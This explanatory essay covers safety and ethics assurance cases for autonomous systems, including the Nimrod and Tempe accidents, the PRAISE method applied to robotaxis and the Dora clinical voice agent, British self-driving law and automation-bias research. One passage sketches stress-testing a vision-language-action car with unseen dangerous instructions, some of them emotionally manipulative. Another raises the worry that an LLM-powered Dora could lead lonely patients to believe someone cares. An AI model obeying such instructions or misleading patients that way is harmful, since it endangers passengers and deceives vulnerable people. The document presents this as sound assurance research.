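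McGeorge and Glomsrud also discuss Phil Koopman and William Widen's proposal to define safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of minimising total risk. Under that definition, a fleet that reduced injuries overall could still fail if it endangered one group. A safety case with a single claim about average risk would not show that failure.

### How assessors attack a case

A useful way to review a safety case is to list "defeaters", statements that would break the argument if true. The maker then has to refute each one, change the system or openly accept the doubt. For the delivery robot, a defeater might be that children on scooters use the same pavements.

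This objection concerns the assumption about walking speed. A child on a scooter at 4 metres per second covers 5.3 metres while the robot reacts and brakes, and the robot travels another 1.5 metres. The robot would have to detect the child almost 7 metres away, but its tests only go up to 4 metres. It could therefore hit the child even if its detection software met its requirement. An assessor might never have found the assumption if the engineers had left it in a spreadsheet instead of stating it in the table.

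Missing hazards are harder to find, because the safety case contains nothing about them for a reviewer to question. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that makers can list types of accident fairly completely, while hazards in how a system functions depend on its design and even its mission. Simulation may reveal some of these hazards, and others appear only after release. A robotaxi company could list collisions thoroughly and still leave out the risk of its cars blocking ambulances. Regular review by people from outside the design team, such as paramedics, would probably help more than a longer list from the same engineers.

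The evidence may also be true but too weak to support the claim. By the calculation used earlier for deaths per mile, the robot's 500 trips without wrongly entering the road only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3 in 500. A fleet making 1,000 trips a day could wrongly enter the road about six times a day and still be consistent with that evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes a 2024 workshop in Manchester on inspection robots, where representatives of six regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what evidence such systems need. The report calls for a mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world trials, since each misses different problems.

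Thresholds need the same scrutiny. SMIRK's 93% threshold came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, though Borg and colleagues then checked that it worked for their system. The limit for a wildfire-detecting satellite in Habli and colleagues' paper has a stronger basis, because the satellite may raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month.

Changes after release can invalidate a safety case that was sound when it was signed. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn that many products depend on a model that another company can update without notice. The maker's test results then describe software that the product no longer runs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements, so that a worsening figure prompts a review. This works for properties the system can measure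 in use, such as how often a robot brakes, but not for how many people the robot failed to see.

### The Nimrod Review and "paper safety"

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe. The design had contained this danger for decades. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence missed it when they drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

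The Nimrod review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm that assumption. When BAE Systems presented its work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". An adviser with no special expertise in aircraft fires could have counted the unresolved hazards and refused to approve the case.

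Critics use the term "paper safety" for when a company produces a long document and a regulator files it, but the machine stays as dangerous as before. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists related complaints from earlier work: engineers get little guidance on making a good argument, cases express uncertainty badly, their value depends on the regulatory culture, and they encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show it is unsafe instead.

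There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce harm. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence of their effectiveness and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Good evidence would be hard to get. When Britain introduced safety cases for its offshore industry, it also gave the industry a new safety regulator, so a later fall in accidents could be due to either change. Researchers could more easily test how well reviews work by planting known flaws in a set of cases and counting how many the assessors find, but this would not show whether reviews save lives.

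Defenders reply that the Nimrod failure was one of attitude, and that a safety case is valuable when engineers use it to think about danger while they can still change the design. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter, have people who know the system write them, and rename them "risk cases". The defenders' reply is reasonable, but it makes the method hard to criticise, since any failure can be blamed on attitude. It is more convincing when a company can show that its safety case led to design changes, as with the retrained sepsis model.

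Publishing safety cases would also help if companies released enough detail. Loba and colleagues mention that Aurora, a maker of self-driving lorries, has released the structure of its argument but not the evidence for its claims. Outsiders can look for missing topics, but they can't check whether any claim is true.

### Cars that take instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and written or spoken words and produce driving actions. A passenger can ask such a system to do something dangerous, a hazard that older safety cases didn't cover. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues give the example of a car that reverses on request without checking what is behind it, in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026).

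Their method, RAISE, extends the usual hazard analysis to include the results of safe instructions as well as dangerous ones. It has one GSN template for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for the claim that it accepts suitable ones. Both are necessary because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first claim but could not complete a journey. Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator. They broke the claims down by nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection.

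The stated context limits the case to the simulator, so it isn't evidence about real roads. The nine situations also divide language coarsely. "Go round him" could mean overtaking, changing lanes or mounting the pavement, and whether it is dangerous depends on who "he" is. The procedure for building the case is also open to Leveson's objection, because engineers write the claims first and then search the system's documents for evidence to support each one.

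An assessor could instead try to make the car obey dangerous instructions, using perhaps 200 that its developers have never seen. Some might be in slang, some might be phrased politely, and one might come from a panicking passenger who says his wife is in labour. If the car refused all 200, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be about 1.5%, and that limit would apply only to instructions like those in the test.

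## Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

A robotaxi company could have a sound safety case without addressing much of what a city's residents care about. Its cars might rarely hit anyone, yet film everyone they pass, put taxi drivers out of work and be inaccessible to people in wheelchairs. The simplest way to have an assessor consider such issues is to list ethical harms and rate them as engineers rate physical ones. The most ambitious is PRAISE, a method from the University of York that extends the safety case into an argument that using the system is ethically acceptable overall.

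### Rating ethical harms

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, first appeared in 2016 and was "almost certainly" the world's first explicitly ethical robotics standard, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) summarises the current edition, which replaced the first in March 2023 and mainly changed the parts that help users identify ethical risks. The guide covers a robot's whole life and adds psychological and social hazards to the physical ones that safety standards already deal with.

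The first edition of BS 8611, as quoted by Winfield and Winkle, defines an ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental ...". An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and the risk depends on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. In their assessment of a toy robot, Winfield and Winkle list each hazard in a table with the risk it creates, a rating of high, medium or low, and the action that would reduce the risk. BS 8611 also suggests how to check that such actions work.

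Rating the hazards is the weakest step. Engineers can estimate how often a brake fails, but there is no agreed scale for how badly a robot deceives its owner, so two careful teams could rate the same hazard "low" and "high". The ratings still help teams decide what to fix first. For a disinfection robot in the radiology department of a European hospital, assessors found nine risks with a high likelihood and devised eight further measures to reduce them.

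Some hazards are also easy to overlook. *EHAZOP* (2024) adapts a method from chemical engineering, in which a group takes each function of a system and uses guide words to imagine how it could go wrong. The group studied Ari, an assistive robot that monitors its user's face and sets up video calls. They realised that a user might lose the skill or the will to call friends unaided, or might start to doubt their own feelings. The group's reference did not specifically list the second hazard. The first could become a testable criterion if an assessor counted the calls a user starts alone before Ari arrives and again six months later.

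BS 8611 is guidance and not a code of practice, so it has no pass mark. A maker who follows it ends up with a list of hazards and remedies, and somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

### From values to requirements

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, begins with what people value instead of what could harm them. A project team first describes how the system will be used and who will be affected. It then asks those people about the system's benefits and harms, its likely effect on people's character, and the duties it might breach. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics respectively. The team ranks the resulting values, turns them into "ethical value requirements", and derives technical requirements from those. A register records each step, so an assessor can trace a product feature back to the value it serves.

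One of the examples in Habli and colleagues, a robot that helps people dress at home, shows what such a trace could look like. The robot monitors its user and can contact a support team, who can also monitor the robot. If users say they value dignity, the ethical requirement might be that nobody watches them undress, and the technical requirement might be that the robot sends the support team no video while it helps with clothes. An assessor can test that in an afternoon. But a user who falls while half dressed may want the support team to see them at once, so the requirement needs an exception that is tested separately.

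Habli and colleagues recommend a method for finding such conflicts, known as SLEEC after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. Engineers write the norms as rules in a formal language, and software checks them for conflicts and redundancy. The software can show, for example, that two rules conflict when a user falls, but people have to decide which rule takes priority.

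IEEE 7000 standardises a process but doesn't specify which values must take priority or how much privacy is enough. Two companies could follow it faithfully and still build dressing robots that respond to a fall in opposite ways.

### How PRAISE works

PRAISE addresses the overall judgement, which the other methods leave open. Porter and colleagues designed it as a template in Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram format used in many safety cases. Its top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose in a stated context will be ethically acceptable. The claim concerns use because a well-designed system can be misused, and good users can't make an unethically built system acceptable.

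Four principles from medical ethics support the top claim. Beneficence means that the system should benefit the people it affects, and non-maleficence means that it should not cause them unjustified harm. Respect for human autonomy means that people should be able to live by their own reasons. Justice means that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy should be fairly distributed. It sits directly below the top claim because whether the system is acceptable depends on this distribution.

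Under a definition from the social contract tradition, a system is ethically acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The objection must be reasonable because anyone can object to anything. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Porter and colleagues imagine people who are not seeking only their own advantage and want terms that others with the same aim could accept. This test is stricter than adding up harms and benefits. In a simple sum, saving 100,000 passengers a few minutes each might outweigh the livelihoods of 300 taxi drivers, but the drivers would still have a reasonable objection if nobody compensated them.

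Transparency has a supporting role in this argument. It covers how the machine works and the decisions people made while building it, and the information should be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. For example, if a fleet keeps failing to give way at certain places, investigators may need to know why its developers chose or changed particular training data.

### The robotaxi example

Porter and colleagues apply the pattern to an imaginary service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The first step is to list the groups affected, what each could gain, and what could still harm them.

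| Group | Expected benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Mobility, convenience and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety and loss of privacy |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets and cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, being filmed, and software that recognises some people less well |
| Taxi drivers | None, unless somebody provides them | Loss of work |
| Workers who build and run the cars | Economic benefits | Exploitation in the supply chain |
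| Developer and operator | Mainly profit | Financial, legal and reputational damage |
| City council | Efficiency and lower costs | Not specified |

Each benefit needs evidence that it is likely, matters to the group concerned and will last. Otherwise a company could use a merely promised benefit to offset a real danger. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". Air quality therefore has to be forecast before launch and measured afterwards. The harms need similar evidence, along with a plan for controlling them over the life of the service.

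The autonomy argument concerns whether the service manipulates or deceives people, whether they can consent to it or opt out, and whether they can stop or avoid a car that malfunctions. It also concerns whether the cars respond to what people themselves consider important. For example, a woman travelling alone at night might not want her taxi to pick up a drunken stag party, even if sharing the ride is efficient and perfectly safe by crash statistics.

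The justice argument then combines the three sets of findings, first ruling out certain combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, no group may bear risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, and the service may not unduly constrain anyone's autonomy. The table currently shows the taxi drivers bearing only risk, which violates the first condition. If the developer and the city can't correct such a combination, the working assumption is that they should not deploy the service.

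The next question is whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Passengers in general might benefit while disabled passengers can't get into the cars, or poorer residents might have to go further to find affordable transport. Either problem could lead to changes in the cars, the service or the streets.

Finally, representatives of the affected groups meet a team from several disciplines and discuss what remains. They use reflective equilibrium, a procedure associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which people move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the proposal until they can all endorse it. For the robotaxis, they might agree on condition that:

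- the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if quality falls below an agreed threshold
- the operating area is modified for vulnerable passengers and pedestrians
- residents are consulted again about effects on their daily habits
- the developer and operator guarantee passengers' privacy
- taxi drivers receive adequate compensation, such as retraining or other work.

An assessor could check most of these conditions. It is much harder to decide whether retraining is "adequate" compensation for a 58-year-old driver with a loan on his cab, and the example leaves this question open.

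### The trial on Dora

The first real system to go through PRAISE was Dora, a voice agent that telephones patients for routine follow-up, most often after cataract surgery. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports interim results from four workshops. Three of its six authors worked at York and three at Ufonia, the company that makes Dora. Twelve National Health Service (NHS) trusts had already commissioned the system, so the exercise reviewed a product in use and did not inform the original decision to release it.

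The argument needed several kinds of evidence. On safety, one study compared Dora's recommendations with those of an ophthalmologist who didn't know what Dora had decided. Dora's sensitivity was 94% (95% interval 85 to 98), meaning it missed about 6 in every 100 patients the specialist would have picked out, and its specificity was 86% (80 to 92). On benefits, a review of 1,015 consecutive calls found that 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of those (60% of completed calls, or 44% of all calls) no longer needed an appointment. In a survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76, the median score for willingness to recommend Dora was 9 out of 10.

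The evidence was much thinner for clinicians. Dora might free them for more skilled work, or it might leave them with only difficult cases and burn them out faster. Trainees might lose the practice that routine calls provide. Individual clinicians also have little say, because hospitals decide whether to use Dora, and clinicians can do less to intervene once it has a list of patients. Some of that loss of control comes with the benefit of ringing 80 people at once, since no clinician could listen in on all those calls. Workshop participants also warned that clinicians might take the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

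Patients who don't speak English or who have cognitive impairments can't use Dora. Kaas and colleagues suggest that these patients may still gain, because automated calls free up appointments. In one cataract service, the average time to follow-up had been six weeks, and the target after Dora's introduction was three to four. But the target doesn't show that follow-up times fell, and the average could fall without any improvement for patients who can't use Dora.

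The team found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, but this finding depended on their earlier analysis being right and on the limits on autonomy not being "undue", a question they had left open. They proposed offering patients a call from a human or a number to ring with concerns, clarifying who is responsible for errors, and offering clinicians training opportunities. They also suggested that hospitals or Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in people and infrastructure.

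The trial therefore did not establish that Dora was ethically acceptable. Environmental damage was outside its scope, and the team had no common measure for weighing a patient's convenience against a clinician's autonomy. They also had no comparison with the safety of calls made by people, so it is hard to say whether missing 6 patients in 100 is an unjustified harm or an improvement.

Dora has since changed. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026) describe it as powered by a large language model and compare how patients respond when earlier and later versions ask about their wellbeing. Patients gave the earlier versions minimal, delayed answers. The 2023 workshops concluded that Dora did not deceive people, but a version that sounds more sympathetic could lead a lonely patient to believe that somebody cares. The argument that Dora does not deceive people would therefore need new evidence.

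### Rival methods

Dora is still the only application named on *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, the page about the method from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. The wider field is young too. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024), which reviewed the literature up to October 2023, listed templates for ethics, fairness and bias as future work.

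The closest alternative to PRAISE is Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), an open-source tool. The University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024) describes its development with the Alan Turing Institute and a British government unit. TEA lets the people involved build more of the argument's structure themselves than PRAISE, which supplies most of it in advance. *Fair by design* (2024) uses TEA for a narrower claim, that an AI system is fair. A narrow claim is easier to test but leaves out other ethical concerns. For example, a diagnostic tool can be fair to every group of patients and still make their doctors' work worse.

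*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) starts from users' requirements and applies a hazard analysis from safety engineering, treating a loss of fairness or reputation as safety engineers treat the loss of an aircraft. AI ethics experts or regulators then validate the evidence. The case study is software that shortlists job applicants. Starting from users makes the assessment more specific, but in recruitment the user may be the employer, while the applicant has the most to lose and never sees the software. PRAISE handles this better because it starts from everyone affected.

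### Who speaks for the people affected

Porter and colleagues recognise that companies with "the deepest pockets" could dominate the discussion. They therefore want strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on its purpose. They considered Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose as if they didn't know their own place in society, but thought it unrealistic to expect this of real participants.

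These safeguards depend on who chooses the representatives and who pays the ethicist. The Dora workshops show the difficulty, because Kaas and colleagues themselves discussed what patients and clinicians could reasonably accept. They planned to involve patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators next. Until those groups have taken part, the finding that most patients would have no reason to object is a prediction of patients' views.

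The result can also depend on how a team defines the groups. If robotaxis benefit pedestrians as a whole but endanger wheelchair users, a company that lists only "pedestrians" would satisfy the rule that no group may bear risk without benefit. Porter and colleagues also leave open whether to count the people who mine the minerals, the workers who label the training images, or people not yet born. They warn that a narrow scope is easier to manage but can become "wilful myopia".

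### What could defeat a justice claim

The claim that nobody could reasonably object cannot itself be tested. Complaints would not refute it, since they might be unreasonable, and a lack of complaints would not support it, since the people harmed might not know about the system. The claims that support it are easier to test. If hospital records showed that patients who can't use Dora still waited six weeks while everyone else waited three, the claim that these patients share in the benefit would fail. If the robotaxis mostly replaced bus journeys and added traffic, residents might lose the cleaner air that was supposed to make up for their risk.

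A useful justice argument would list such defeaters in advance, along with what happens if one turns out to be true. The air-quality condition in the robotaxi example comes close, because it has a measurement, a threshold and a consequence. Porter and colleagues admit that methods are lacking for many of the other quantities, including psychological harm and limits on autonomy. They would record the uncertainty in the argument and let participants take it into account. That is honest, but an assessor would still have no way to tell a tolerable gap in the evidence from one that defeats the argument.

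### Whether ethical acceptability can be certified

Critics have doubted whether ethical principles can support such an argument. A common complaint is that AI principles are not binding, and the researcher Luke Munn calls them meaningless and isolated from engineering practice. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms, provides a place to argue about conflicts between principles, and connects to detailed work such as checking training data. This answers Munn's two charges well, but PRAISE is not binding unless a regulator requires an ethics case.

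Another worry is that the format makes value judgements look more authoritative than they are. In a diagram, "the distribution is equitable" appears in the same kind of box as "the brakes stop the car within 1.6 metres", and a busy official may read both as engineering results. Porter and colleagues insist that PRAISE supports human deliberation without replacing it, and that it is not an algorithm or a checklist. Writing the reasoning down also lets outsiders challenge it, which they can't do when a company says only that it takes ethics seriously.

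This reply describes how people should use the pattern, but safety cases have shown that companies can turn a thinking tool into paperwork. Porter and colleagues do propose judging PRAISE by whether it is practicable, reveals issues that other methods miss, and leads to concrete changes. The Dora team reports that the workshops were practicable and revealed risks to clinicians, but nobody checked whether an ordinary staff consultation would have found the same risks. Kaas and colleagues report suggested changes but not whether anyone made them.

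A certifier could reasonably confirm that a company identified the affected groups, consulted them, published its evidence and kept its promises to taxi drivers. Certifying the service as "ethically acceptable" would go much further, because the certifier would also be declaring that anyone who still objects is being unreasonable. That decision probably belongs with a body that the objectors can vote out or challenge in court, such as the council that licenses the taxis. An ethics case could help councillors make it, particularly if it records who refused to agree and why.

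## Assigning responsibility when no human is in direct control

The worry in the Dora workshops that clinicians would be blamed for a machine's errors arises wherever a machine makes decisions with a person nearby. Part of the confusion is that "responsible" has three meanings. A person or company is answerable if they have to explain what happened and put it right, at fault if they behaved worse than they should have, and liable if they have to pay for the damage. When a careless driver hits a cyclist, the driver is usually all three, even if an insurer covers the payment. When a delivery robot hits a cyclist, the operator may have to explain what happened and the insurer may have to pay, but there may be nobody at fault.

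### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

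| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The software classes her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and loses track of her movement with each change |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses its response for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
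| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Several decisions by Uber contributed to what this table shows. Its engineers did not design the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them. The engineers left emergency braking to the operator. They also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its system switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

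Uber's test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

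Vasquez was breaking it too. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. Herzberg was 107 metres away when the software first detected her, and at 45 mph (20 metres per second), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 59 metres.

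The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. Uber quickly settled with the family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber had to pay a settlement and account for its conduct, but Vasquez was the only person a criminal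 court held at fault.

### Blame and the nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. It later emerged that managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks and had told staff to cut corners when testing valves.

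Famous accidents chosen to illustrate an idea can show that blame sometimes doesn't match control, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to estimate how much control each party had in a large sample of accidents and compare that with where courts and newspapers put the blame.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea only in part, because Elish is concerned with people who had limited control and Vasquez could have braked at any moment. But the investigators described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Visual Expert, a human factors website, criticises them for accepting this and still naming her as the probable cause. It seems fair to say that she broke a clear rule and that Uber ran its tests in a way that made it likely somebody would. The criminal case, however, dealt only with her breach.

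Who is blamed for a crash also affects what gets fixed. Dismissing the operator would have left the next one just as likely to get bored. After the crash, Uber brought back the second crew member, installed a camera that chimes when the operator looks away, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed the software to account for people crossing in the middle of a block. These changes would have helped with any inattentive operator. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

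### Three roles in British law

Britain has gone further than most countries in assigning responsibility in advance. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which is not yet fully in force, sets the careful and competent safety standard and creates three roles.

| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | The company that stands behind a vehicle's self-driving feature | The vehicle goes on driving safely and legally wherever ministers have authorised it to drive itself |
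| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control while the feature is driving | Taking over when the vehicle demands it, and their own fitness to drive |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | The company that oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is expected to drive | Detecting and dealing with problems during the journey |

The Act requires every authorised vehicle to have a self-driving entity at all times, named in a public register. The EPSRC's 2010 principles for robots proposed a similar arrangement. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence with a person at the controls, ministers can order the entity to prevent a repeat, make it compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. To judge whether there would have been an offence, authorities imagine a human driver and assume that nothing can be proved about that driver's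 state of mind, so they don't have to establish what the software intended.

The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives itself. This immunity lasts until the vehicle issues a "transition demand" and the time allowed for taking over runs out. It can continue even then if the vehicle doesn't deal safely, as it is required to, with a person's failure to respond. It also covers someone who takes over just before a crash that the vehicle has already made unavoidable, provided they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver could. It doesn't cover being drunk, leaving the vehicle parked illegally, failing to pay a toll, or tampering with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

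A defendant who claims the immunity must prove they were the user-in-charge at the time. In practice they will need the car's data, which the company holds. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to this data among the questions British insurers still want settled.

The Act's harshest penalties are for companies that give ministers false or misleading safety information, or withhold information they had to provide. The maximum sentence is five years, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Ministers can require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for this information. If the company commits the basic offence, that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who consent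 to the offence are guilty too. These rules place responsibility higher in the organisation, the opposite of what happened in Tempe. However, the Act requires only that the nominated person agree, and sets no minimum seniority, so a company could nominate a junior compliance officer and create a new crumple zone.

The division of responsibility between the operator and the self-driving entity will probably cause arguments. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of a driverless van that sets out with mud on a sensor. The operator may have been responsible for cleaning it, but the entity's software may also have needed to prevent the van from starting. Under the Act, the entity avoids sanctions for the van's bad driving only if the operator's breach was the sole cause.

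The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with compensation separately. If a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally to blame, which may be the manufacturer, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* explains. This suits victims well because an injured cyclist, for example, can claim from the insurer and leave it to pursue the software company.

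None of this clearly helps in a case like Tempe. Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately if needed, so a safety driver has no immunity. Since 3 September 2026, people in London have been able to use Uber to book cars that run Wayve's software with a safety driver on board. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that the driver's supervising role may also exclude these cars from the 2018 rule that insurers pay. An injured person would then have to prove negligence or a defect.

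### Drivers who only supervise

UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that steer a car and control its speed under a person's supervision. Its introduction states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor the road and the system at all times (UN Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2024).

The January 2026 amendments keep that principle. When the system initiates overtaking, the driver may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere, and the system checks that the driver is looking ahead. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group in Brussels, objects that looking at the road doesn't prove that a driver is paying attention. It also objects that the driver keeps all the legal responsibility for a task that people do badly, and that no EU agency records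 and investigates crashes involving such systems.

Tesla has made the objection urgent. The Dutch vehicle authority has approved Tesla Assisted Driving, the European name for the company's supervised self-driving software, and ten other countries have accepted that approval. In April, ETSC criticised the prospect that one national decision could lead to hands-off driving in cities across the EU, in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). The Dutch authority has since approved an update that warns inattentive drivers earlier, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). France will support it, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026).

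There is a reasonable case for the UN rule. It makes clear who has to watch the road, and drivers might watch it less if they knew the manufacturer would be responsible for everything. But the rule is fair only if ordinary people can do what it requires, and researchers have tested whether they can.

### What the experiments found

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people resume control and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, which real drivers will rarely have done. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

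Rules for handing control back to a driver should not be based on average response times, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study in which 26 people took over driving when asked, without any emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds for those who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but individual times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 900 metres in 26 seconds. Some of these drivers were probably slow because they had no reason to hurry, so the longest times are weak evidence of how people respond in emergencies. They do show that a car designed around the median will regularly hand over to someone who isn't ready.

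Reaction time matters only if the person realises that they have to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit warnings about the system's limits. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object, though with this sample size the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. This is the best evidence for the safety council's complaint, since an eye-tracking camera would have classed all 21 as attentive.

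Similar failures occur outside driving. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65% of the time. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it automation bias.

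Specialists, like students with nothing at stake, can defer to automated advice that is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped, but a hospital that relied on its senior staff to catch the software's mistakes would have missed more than half of them.

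### A measurable criterion for oversight

A requirement for "effective human oversight", like the one in the EU's AI Act, can't be tested until someone specifies what the overseer has to catch and how often. The table uses invented figures to show what a criterion would need.

| Element | Supervised car | Radiologist using AI |
|---|---|---|
| The error to catch | The car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle | The software suggests the wrong category |
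| The people tested | Ordinary buyers, including older and disabled drivers | Staff of every grade who will use it |
| Conditions | After an hour without incident | At the end of a normal shift, with errors as rare as in real use |
| Time available | Four seconds | The usual time per patient |
| Pass mark | 95 of 100 avoid a collision | 90 of 100 planted errors corrected |
| Cost of overriding | Few drivers brake for nothing | Few correct suggestions rejected |
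| If the person fails | The car brakes by itself | A second reader sees doubtful cases |

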